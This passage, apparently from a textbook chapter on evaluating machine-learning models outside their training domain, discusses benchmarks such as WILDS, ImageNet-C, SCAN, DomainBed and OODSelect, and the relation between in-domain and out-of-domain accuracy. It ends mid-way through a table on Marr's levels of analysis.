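The tumour task in WILDS is a good example of the design. The model must decide whether the central part of a 96-by-96-pixel square from a tissue slide contains tumour tissue. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 squares from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the out-of-domain test has 85,054 squares from ten slides at another hospital. A further hospital supplies validation data. Half the squares in each set contain a tumour, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a change in label frequencies. In the WILDS experiments, ordinary training gave an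 average accuracy of 93.2% in-domain and 70.3% at the test hospital.

The 23-point gap combines the effect of new slides with the effect of a new hospital. The 33,560 in-domain test squares come from the same 30 slides as the training squares, so a model that had learned the peculiarities of those slides would score higher on them than on squares from new slides. The 85,054 out-of-domain test squares come from only ten slides at one hospital. Squares from the same slide resemble each other, so a standard error that treats them as independent would be much too small. One hospital is also too few to estimate how the model would do at a typical hospital.

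Researchers also define "in-domain" differently for the same data. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) trains on two of the three training hospitals and reports results on the third as in-domain. By the definition used here, that third hospital is out-of-domain, so its score is not comparable with the 93.2%.

The same work trains chest X-ray models on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images, and tests them on 112,120 images from other hospitals with different scanners and procedures. Tests like this are realistic, but the patients, the equipment, and how common each disease is all change at once, and the way people assigned the labels may change too. If accuracy falls, you can't tell from the score alone which change was responsible. Testers can narrow down the cause by matching the two sets on known factors, such as disease frequency, and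 having the same doctors relabel a sample from each.

The typical accuracy drop in a benchmark differs from the typical drop in practice, because a benchmark may exclude datasets with small drops. Koh and colleagues excluded some datasets because accuracy barely fell, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations and one on judging the sentiment of reviews by different users. A developer who assumes that every new source lowers accuracy by 20 points would be too pessimistic about such tasks.

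### Artificial corruption

A test that is easier to build alters the original inputs by computer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation, to the ImageNet test images at five strengths each.

This design reuses the original images' labels, so nobody has to collect new ones. Each damaged image can easily be compared with its original, and the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much. At the highest strengths, such as the heavy pixelation in the ResNet-50 experiment, the image may no longer show enough to identify the object, so it is worth checking that people still can.

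Corruption tests are less useful for predicting performance on new real data. Koh and colleagues cite findings that models can be robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset, and that one method improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. They also cite work in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved accuracy on real blurry photographs. So a corruption test is most informative when the model's inputs will have that kind of damage.

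The test also loses its purpose if developers train on the same corruptions, because the damaged pictures are then in-domain. It is still difficult for recent methods. When Dong and colleagues added disturbances such as wind noise in the sound and poor focus in the video, all nine training methods they compared lost significant accuracy.

### Splitting the data by structure

Testers can also create an out-of-domain test from a single dataset by choosing which items go into training. The classic example is SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that Lake and Baroni (2018) generated for *Generalization without Systematicity*. Each command is paired with the actions that carry it out, so "jump twice" is paired with two jump actions. With a random split, their best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly.

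They then trained the networks on commands that needed at most 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed more. The best accuracy was about 21%. In another split, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs, and the test used commands such as "jump twice". The networks got almost none of these right. But a similar split for "turn left" gave about 90%, since the training data contained turn-left actions as part of other commands. How badly the networks failed therefore depended a good deal on which commands the researchers held back.

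These results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence of a limit on what networks can do. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports 99.7% accuracy on the length split from a large language model that was given 14 worked examples and prompted to break each command into simpler ones. This closed the gap, but under different conditions. Lake and Baroni trained their networks only on the SCAN training commands, while the language model had been trained on a large amount of text and code, which may have included SCAN itself.

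A split can also control how far the test items are from the training data. Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, trained image networks to estimate the shorter of two bars in a chart as a percentage of the longer. They divided the possible ratios into 94 narrow ranges, reserved 19 for the test, and chose 28 others for training in one of four ways: at random, spread as evenly as possible, as far as possible from the test ratios, or only from the smallest ratios available.

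All the networks were then scored on the same test, so differences in its difficulty can't explain differences in their scores. The networks were accurate with random or evenly spread training ratios and less reliable with the other two selections. When few training values were available, an even spread gave more stable results than random selection. Across 800 networks, the errors depended mainly on the distance between training and test values. This result is very clear, but few real tasks have a single number that measures that distance.

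### Challenge sets, contrast sets and templates

The tests described so far change many items in roughly the same way. If you suspect that a network relies on a particular shortcut, you can instead use a challenge set such as HANS.

A contrast set is a test made by slightly editing existing items. Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked specialists to make small changes to items from ten language datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. For example, a film review that ends "but the acting saves it" might be edited to end "but the acting sinks it". On a set of film reviews, a BERT model got 93.8% of the originals right and 84.2% of the edited versions. It got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews.

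The last figure is the most useful of the three. If a model's rule ignores the edited words, it gives the same answer to both versions and must get one of them wrong, so it can't score above 50% on such pairs. Contrast sets are also easy to compare with the original test because most of each item stays the same. But they depend on what the editors think of changing, and an edited sentence may be unnatural or harder to read. People's answers to a sample of the edited items can show whether that has happened. The scores above are from 2020 and are not a guide to current language models.

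SpuriVerse is a more recent challenge set, for models that answer questions about pictures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built it in five steps:

1. They collected 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911.
2. GPT-4o picked out errors that a misleading feature might explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. People checked its 1,717 suggestions and kept 194.
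3. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of similar scenes with and without the feature.
4. An image generator produced ten pictures of each kind for every question.
5. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the feature than without it. This left 124.

The 15 models tested got between 15.3% and 37.9% of the 124 original questions right, while random guessing would get 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models got between 64% and 85%. These were leading models in early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

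The selection of questions explains part of the low scores. GPT-4o had the joint lowest score, 15.3%, and every question was one that it had previously got wrong. Some questions also passed the final filter by chance. Suppose a model is 60% accurate with or without the feature. With ten pictures of each kind, it will still do at least 30 points worse with the feature about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models will do so about a third of the time. But 124 of the 194 questions passed, roughly twice that share, so misleading features probably cause many of the errors. Measuring the size of the effect would require new pictures for the selected questions.

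The models' reliance on these features is also fairly easy to change. Telling GPT-4o to watch out for misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of misleading feature it had not been trained on. The fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points.

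Testers can use templates to change details of a problem that should not affect how to solve it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled them in 50 different ways to make 5,000 questions. Many models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. A model that had memorised the originals would show such a drop, but so would one that makes more mistakes with larger numbers, so testers should keep the arithmetic equally hard.

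For the strongest models, this gap had closed by 2024, when GPT-4o averaged about 95% on both the original 100 questions and the new versions. At that accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is about 2 points, so a small difference between two versions of the test isn't evidence that a model is sensitive to names. A harder variant adds a sentence that sounds relevant but isn't, for instance that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. In 2024, accuracy on these questions fell by about 32 points for GPT-4o and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

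### Domains the model has already seen

A test domain may be new only to the last stage of training. Most image networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, and many out-of-domain tests contain ordinary photographs much like ImageNet's. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), Yu, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in PACS, a dataset with four styles of picture. They trained a network on three styles and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each style in turn. In one version they retrained the whole network, and in the other they retrained only the last layer, so that the network kept most of what it had learned from ImageNet.

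| Test style | Accuracy after retraining only the last layer | Accuracy after retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

The three training styles raised accuracy a lot when the test images were sketches, but not at all when they were photographs. The score of over 97% on photographs is therefore poor evidence that a network can apply what it learns from paintings, cartoons and sketches to photographs, since the network could probably classify photographs already.

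A second comparison, on the Office-Home dataset, supports this. When the network had learned from ImageNet's pictures and labels, retraining only the last layer worked better than retraining everything (67.9% against 65.5%). When it had learned from the pictures without labels, retraining everything worked much better (57.3% against 43.4%). Retraining a whole network can also damage useful features it already has, so these results don't prove that the earlier training gave the network information about the test domain. But Yu and colleagues found that, in most cases, the more a test domain resembled ImageNet, the less the network gained from full retraining.

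They recommend starting from weights learned without labels, or from scratch, when comparing training methods. Someone who only wants to use the model can keep the better weights, but should then describe the domain as new to the fine-tuning data rather than as new to the model.

### Tuning on the test domain

Developers must choose settings such as how fast a network learns and when to stop training. If they choose them by accuracy on the out-of-domain test, that accuracy no longer shows how the model does in a domain they had no access to.

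*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much this can distort comparisons. Researchers had proposed dozens of specialised training methods for new domains but tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, each with several domains. They compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training on the pooled data. Each time, they held out one domain for testing, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

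They also compared three ways to choose among the 20 combinations:

- Set aside part of each training domain and choose the model that does best on those parts together. This assumes that the new domain is similar to the old ones.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings that work best on the domains left out. This assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other.
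- Choose by accuracy on data from the test domain. This isn't possible for a truly unknown domain, but it gives an idea of how much better the choice could have been.

With the first rule, ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the held-out domains. The best specialised method reached 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule the researchers used. They had given ordinary training a larger network than most earlier studies used, varied the training pictures by cropping and recolouring them, and tuned the settings carefully. Earlier reports of progress may have partly reflected weak baselines.

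Choosing settings on the test domain raised the average for ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%, but the effect can be far larger on a single dataset. In Colored MNIST, the link between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains. Invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain, scored 51.8% when the researchers chose its settings on training domains and 70.2% when they chose them on the test domain. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and 58.5%, respectively. Comparing the 70.2% with the 52.0% would show an 18-point improvement, although the method has no advantage when settings for both are chosen on training domains.

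Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They don't rule out that specialised methods can help, and a more recent comparison by Dong and colleagues suggests that some do. That comparison involved 7,402 networks and applied a similar protocol to tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text. On judging sentiment, the best specialised method was only one point better than ordinary training (66.6% against 65.6%). On detecting faults in motors from vibration and sound, the best one led by about eight points (78.2% against 69.9%). Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal overall, which seems to understate the gain on the motor task. But one of the best methods on the kitchen task came last on the motor task, behind ordinary training, so a method's success on one task is not a good reason to expect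 it on another.

The simplest protection is to keep a validation domain separate from the test domain, as WILDS does with its hospitals. Using several test domains also helps, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. Yu and colleagues chose settings on the test data to measure how much this raised the average score. In one group of three domains, the gain was 0.49 points when they chose settings separately for each domain and 0.10 points when they used the same settings for all three.

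### Tests that leave the shortcut intact

A model can also pass an out-of-domain test because its shortcut still works there. Model B from the animal-picture example classifies pictures by their backgrounds alone. If photographs from another country are taken with different cameras, in different light and landscapes, but 95% of the cows still stand on grass, Model B will again get 90%, even though it still can't recognise a cow on a beach.

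A test can expose a shortcut only if it includes enough items on which the shortcut and the right rule give different answers. Testers can check this by training a second network on the suspected cue alone, for example on the same photographs with the animals painted out. If this network also gets about 90% of the new pictures right, a high score on them is no evidence that a model uses the animals. If it does no better than guessing, a model with a high score must be using something besides the background. The other cue could still be a shortcut, such as the texture of the animal's coat, and would need its own test.

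## Whether in-domain scores predict out-of-domain scores

Labelled data from a new domain are often expensive, and a developer may have none before a model goes into use. For many models and many kinds of shift, the in-domain score is a good guide to the out-of-domain score, at least for telling which of two models will do better. There are clear exceptions, though, and even when the two scores are strongly related over a whole test set, models with better in-domain scores can do worse on many of its items.

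### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* presents the best evidence for trusting the in-domain score alone. John Miller and his colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours (which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures) to modern neural networks. They tested each model on one test set from its training domain and one from another domain, then plotted the two scores as a point. For most of the domain shifts they tried, the points fell close to a straight line.

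The line is straightest if you first convert each accuracy with the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. A percentage point counts for more near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

The researchers measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-domain scores that the line accounts for:

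| Training data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The re-collected ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
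| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, networks that started from ImageNet weights | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more CIFAR-10 pictures only moved it along the line. On these shifts, two models with the same in-domain accuracy will therefore have similar out-of-domain accuracy, whatever their design. The obvious way to improve out-of-domain accuracy is to improve in-domain accuracy. Two models with similar accuracy can still fail on different items, as the ResNet-50 copies did on ObjectNet.

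The tumour task from WILDS was the clearest exception. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the test hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise were another exception, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure (covariance) as the pictures.

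Earlier training on other data sometimes changed the line relating in-domain to out-of-domain accuracy. Networks that started from ImageNet weights stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different one for the wildlife photographs. ImageNet networks tested on CIFAR-10's classes without any training on CIFAR-10 had more similar accuracies on the old and new pictures, which suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop in accuracy on the new ones.

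### Why a line might appear

The model of item difficulty from the previous section implies that if we plot the probits of networks' accuracies on any two tests against each other, the points fall on a line. This is because the probit undoes the $\Phi$ in the model's formula for accuracy, leaving a linear function of the network's skill on each test. Harder items in the new domain lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty there makes it flatter. But the model assumes that one kind of skill determines accuracy on every test.

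Miller and his colleagues prove a similar result for two classes of input, each a list of $d$ numbers. The classes form round clouds centred on the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and adds a push of length $\beta$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

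$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The result no longer holds if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A new domain that reverses a spurious correlation is similar, because the shift changes the feature the models rely on.

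### A worked line and effective robustness

Suppose researchers have tested many models in a new domain and fitted this line:

$$\text{probit(out)} = 0.9 \times \text{probit(in)} - 0.6$$

A model with 90% accuracy in-domain has a probit of 1.28. The line gives $0.9 \times 1.28 - 0.6 \approx 0.55$, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. Other scores work the same way:

| In-domain accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
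|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted out-of-domain accuracy | 56% | 71% | 81% | 93% |

If a model with 90% in-domain accuracy gets 78% outside its domain, and the line predicts 71%, it is 7 points above the line. Researchers call this difference effective robustness, which measures how much better the model does than its in-domain score alone predicts.

Effective robustness has a fairly large margin of error because both scores are uncertain. With 1,000 items in each test set, the 95% interval around the 7 points is about ±4 points, even if the line is exact. A model with high effective robustness also isn't necessarily the best choice. A model that scores 80% in-domain and 62% outside is 6 points above the line, but a model on the line that scores 90% in-domain would score 9 points higher in the new domain.

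We could predict the 71% from the in-domain score only because we already knew the line. Fitting that line requires labelled data from the new domain and results for many other models. Without these, a developer whose model scores 90% in-domain may have good reason to expect that a 95% model would do better in the new domain, but can't tell whether their own model will score 85% or 60% there.

### Rankings that carry over

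Moritz Hardt, who defends test sets, accepts that accuracy levels don't carry over between datasets. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and found that ImageNet models did significantly worse on it. They argue that ImageNet's pictures are unusually stereotypical because its creators looked at the images, not only the captions, when selecting them. Model rankings may be more stable than accuracy levels, since they barely changed on the test set that Recht and colleagues re-collected.

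In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this with a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as they could. ImageNot is the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures per class, but the two share no classes. They chose pictures from LAION by how well the caption matched the definition of a class, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine network designs from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to much newer ones.

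The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracies ran from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking to expect and could have tuned the networks, even unconsciously, until it appeared. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning options in advance and gave every design the same budget. They conclude that a benchmark's main purpose is to rank models reliably, and that it can do this even with noisy labels.

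The ImageNot results are strong evidence that progress on ImageNet was not peculiar to ImageNet. They are evidence about network designs, however, because the researchers retrained every network on the new data. A hospital can use such a ranking to choose a design to train on its own scans. If it buys a finished network instead, it needs to know how that network performs on scans it was not trained on, which ImageNot did not test.

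The nine designs also differ a lot in accuracy, and rankings are less stable when models have similar accuracy. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. *LOVM* (2023) uses many datasets to compare models that link images and text, and finds that ranking them by ImageNet accuracy misses real changes in their order from one dataset to another.

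### Inverse relations

Higher in-domain accuracy can also come with lower out-of-domain accuracy, for instance when a model improves in-domain by relying more on a shortcut. Wenzel and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a large study and reported none.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy in the tumour task. They took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, extra passes raised in-domain accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

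In-domain accuracy varied so little among these models that the pattern was hard to see. The researchers therefore also trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time, with a penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features. The resulting 24,000 models covered a much wider range. Among them, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-domain accuracy and then fell, so the model that did best at the new hospital was not the one that did best in-domain.

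Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss these falling trends. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all ten networks together. The trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-domain accuracy but very different out-of-domain accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern. Using many network designs does not necessarily help, since different designs may learn similar rules.

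They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. The clearest cases were in Waterbirds and a set of research papers from different years. In both, stopping training when in-domain accuracy peaked gave a worse model for the new data than stopping at another point. Researchers commonly choose models by in-domain accuracy, which is one of the three selection rules that DomainBed compared. Those who do may never find the models that perform best outside the training domain.

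*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy negative, even without a shortcut.

### How a rising total can hide a decline

Overall accuracy outside can rise along the line while accuracy on some of the items falls. Suppose the out-of-domain test has 1,000 items, and we compare a model that has 80% accuracy in-domain with one that has 90%:

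| | Model with 80% in-domain | Model with 90% in-domain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 items | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| 300 items | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| All 1,000 items | 67% | 71.5% | +4.5 points |

The total rises by 4.5 points because $0.7 \times 15 - 0.3 \times 20 = 4.5$. It would fall only if the declining group made up more than about 43% of the test. In a study that plots only the totals, these two models would appear to be evidence for accuracy on the line, although the second makes 60 more mistakes than the first on the 300 items in the declining group.

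Worst-group accuracy would expose the decline, but only if someone had labelled the 300 items as a group.

### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed an algorithm, OODSelect, that looks for such items without group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train many varied models on the training domain. The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset. Record each model's in-domain accuracy and whether it gets each out-of-domain item right.
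2. Divide the models at random into three groups, with 60%, 20% and 20% of them.
3. Decide how many items, $S$, to select. Give every item $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and compute each model's weighted accuracy on the out-of-domain items.
4. Using the first group of models, adjust the weights step by step to minimise

$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}, \text{acc}_{\text{out}}^{s}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

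5. Use the second group of models to choose among the selections, and report the correlation for the third group.

The first term is the correlation, across models, between the probit of in-domain accuracy and the probit of accuracy on the selected items. It is negative when models with higher in-domain accuracy tend to do worse on those items. The second term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the number of selected items near $S$. Most weights end up close to 0 or 1.

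The researchers call a correlation weak if it lies between −0.3 and 0.3. These are the largest subsets they list with a clearly negative one:

| New domain | All items | Correlation, all items | Selected items | Correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, selected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
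| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |

In two other image datasets, the largest such subsets have 800 of 2,656 items and 250 of 3,929. Only the X-ray subset contains more than half of its test set. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. It is positive for hospital 5, which suggests that extreme models produced the negative correlation at that hospital.

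Random subsets of the same size as the algorithm's usually kept the positive correlation. But an algorithm that searches thousands of items for a subset with a negative correlation will find one by chance, so the test on separate models is essential. For the X-rays, the researchers also selected items using some families of network and tested the selection on others, where the correlation was weaker but still negative.

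The selected items could simply be hard or mislabelled. The researchers used the items that models most often got wrong as a comparison set, and found that the correlation on them was usually near zero. That makes sense for items that every model gets wrong, since worse models can't score higher than better ones on them. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes the researchers as having separated out the items most often missed, but OODSelect does not remove them.

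This comparison does not fully rule out wrong labels. In a task with two possible answers, a model that answers a mislabelled item correctly is marked wrong, so better models seem to do worse on such items. The comparison sets themselves had correlations as low as −0.44 for the X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5. Having experts relabel a random sample of the selected items would be a better check.

A negative correlation over 77% of the X-rays can arise even if models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on only some of those X-rays. In the constructed example, accuracy on 300 items falls from 60% for the weaker in-domain model to 40% for the better one. If we add 400 items that both models get right, accuracy on all 700 still falls, from 83% to 74%. The correlation also doesn't show how large the decline is, because it can be strongly negative when accuracy falls by only a point or two.

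It is often hard to tell what the selected items have in common. At the wildlife location, they included infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden bobcats, while the items left out looked more like the training pictures. In the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common among the selected items (68%) than in the whole set (61%). Automatically generated descriptions were unreliable. Choosing the pictures least similar to the training data did not reveal the same problem and often gave a positive correlation.

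Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy "is often" an artifact of aggregation, but changed this to "can be" in the published abstract. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Their OODSelect results show that the correlation can be strong overall and still reverse on some groups of items. The results do not yet show how much accuracy models lose on those items or how often shortcuts are the cause.

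### When a shift exposes a shortcut

In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy might rise together because models rarely rely on shortcuts, or because their shortcuts still work in the new domain. In a simple case, we can work out when a test would distinguish these explanations.

Suppose one model follows a cue that agrees with the right answer on 95% of in-domain items, and another follows a sound rule that is right 90% of the time in every domain. The first model scores higher in-domain, and it still scores higher in a new domain where the cue is right 93% of the time. The second model scores higher only where the cue is right less than 90% of the time, so a test that weakens the correlation between the cue and the right answer only slightly won't reverse the ranking.

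Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive general necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy no longer have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading out-of-domain datasets they audited still show this correlation, known as accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a training method removes reliance on spurious features, which may be why ordinary training does so well on them.

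If the conditions for a good test of shortcuts rule out a linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, a dataset that shows one does not meet them. But a dataset can lack this relationship and still not be a good test of shortcuts, as with the CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise.

*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of individual datasets. In the WILDS satellite task, for example, the test images come from later years, but nobody designed the test to reverse a correlation in the training images. The clinical experiments in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did include such reversals, and models trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance when the artificial correlation was extremely strong. Training methods designed for new domains helped in those cases, but the models still performed poorly.

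Reversals that strong may be uncommon in practice. A cue that keeps working in every domain where people use the model raises the model's average accuracy, so someone could reasonably call it useful instead of spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the cue can still harm the people for whom it fails, even if the average hides this. To test for this harm without altering data artificially, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events such as a pandemic, which change real data in ways no developer planned.

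### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may have plenty of inputs from the new domain but no right answers for them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the inputs and the model's outputs alone:

- Average Thresholded Confidence uses the probability that the model gives its own answer. It finds a threshold such that, on labelled in-domain data, the share of items above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. The share of new items above the same threshold is the estimate.
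- Difference of Confidences compares the model's average confidence on the new inputs with its average confidence in-domain.
- Agreement methods need several models. Where accuracy on the line holds, the share of items on which two models give the same answer often follows nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so a tester can fit the line to it and use that line to predict accuracy.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 out-of-domain datasets with 1,444 trained models. They used rank correlation to compare the methods' scores with the models' actual performance. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, so they probably overstated how well the methods work on natural shifts, such as data from a new hospital or camera.

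One likely reason is that damage to an image removes information, which tends to lower the model's confidence along with its accuracy. But a model that relies on a shortcut can lose accuracy without losing confidence. Model B from the animal-picture example, for instance, uses only the background. If half of the new pictures have unusual but clear backgrounds, Model B may be as confident as before. The threshold method would then estimate its accuracy at 90%, while the real accuracy is 47.4%.

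An estimate based only on a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect some changes. When a website tightens its rules on abusive comments, the right answers change, but the comments and the model's outputs may not. If they don't, the estimate will stay the same.

A small labelled sample from the new domain is often more useful than a label-free estimate. If a model's true accuracy there is about 71%, 100 randomly chosen items with correct labels will measure it to within about 9 points, and 400 items to within about 4.4. Label-free estimates could still help a developer notice that something has changed and decide when to collect labels.

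### How much an in-domain lead is worth

A small in-domain lead predicts which model will do better out of domain less reliably than a large one, even when the points lie close to a line. Suppose the worked line fits a large set of models with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and the probits of their out-of-domain accuracies have a standard deviation of 1. Models then typically fall 0.1 probit units above or below the line, or about 3.4 points near 71% accuracy. If these deviations are independent and normally distributed, a model with 90% in-domain accuracy will also be more accurate out of domain than a model with 80% in-domain accuracy in more than 99% of cases. For models with in-domain accuracies of 91% and 90%, the figure is only about 65%.

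Hardt is right that a benchmark can identify large improvements that carry over to other data, and a developer choosing between models that score 80% and 90% should usually start with the higher-scoring one. But the results of Teney and colleagues are a good reason to use a labelled validation set from another domain when choosing among ten versions with almost the same score or deciding when to stop training.

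Even a large lead in accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will do better for a particular group of patients or users. OODSelect needs hundreds of models and labelled out-of-domain data, which most developers don't have. But anyone with two models and some labelled data from the new domain can list the items that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. If those items share a property, such as being infrared photographs, the developer can collect more items with that property and check whether the stronger model does worse on those too.

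## Describing a model at several levels of abstraction

Every test described so far needs examples from the new domain, and nobody can collect examples of every kind of input a model will receive. Knowing how the model works can partly make up for missing examples. Someone who knows that Model B from the animal-picture example classifies animals by the background can predict that it will misclassify a cow on a beach, without having a picture of one.

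Explaining how a neural network works can mean describing the task that shaped it, the steps that lead from an input to an answer, or the numbers inside the network. Researchers study these in different ways, and the results support different kinds of prediction.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can describe any system that processes information at three levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want researchers to apply his scheme to neural networks, illustrate it with a supermarket cash register:

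- The computational level is the problem that the system solves. The cash register adds up prices.
- The algorithmic level is the way it represents information and the steps it follows. It might use decimal numbers, add the last digits first and carry the tens.
- The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as gears or a silicon chip.

The term "computational level" is a little misleading, because it refers to what a system does, not how it computes. Two cash registers can reach the same totals by different steps, or follow the same steps with different parts.

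The table below lists each level's question, some methods, and the kind of prediction the level supports. The questions and methods mostly follow *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | Question | Methods for neural networks | Typical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Study the training objective; compare answers with an ideal solution | Which kinds of input will be harder than others |
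| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Look for patterns in errors; ask for similarity judgements; use challenge sets | Which inputs will cause a particular step to fail |
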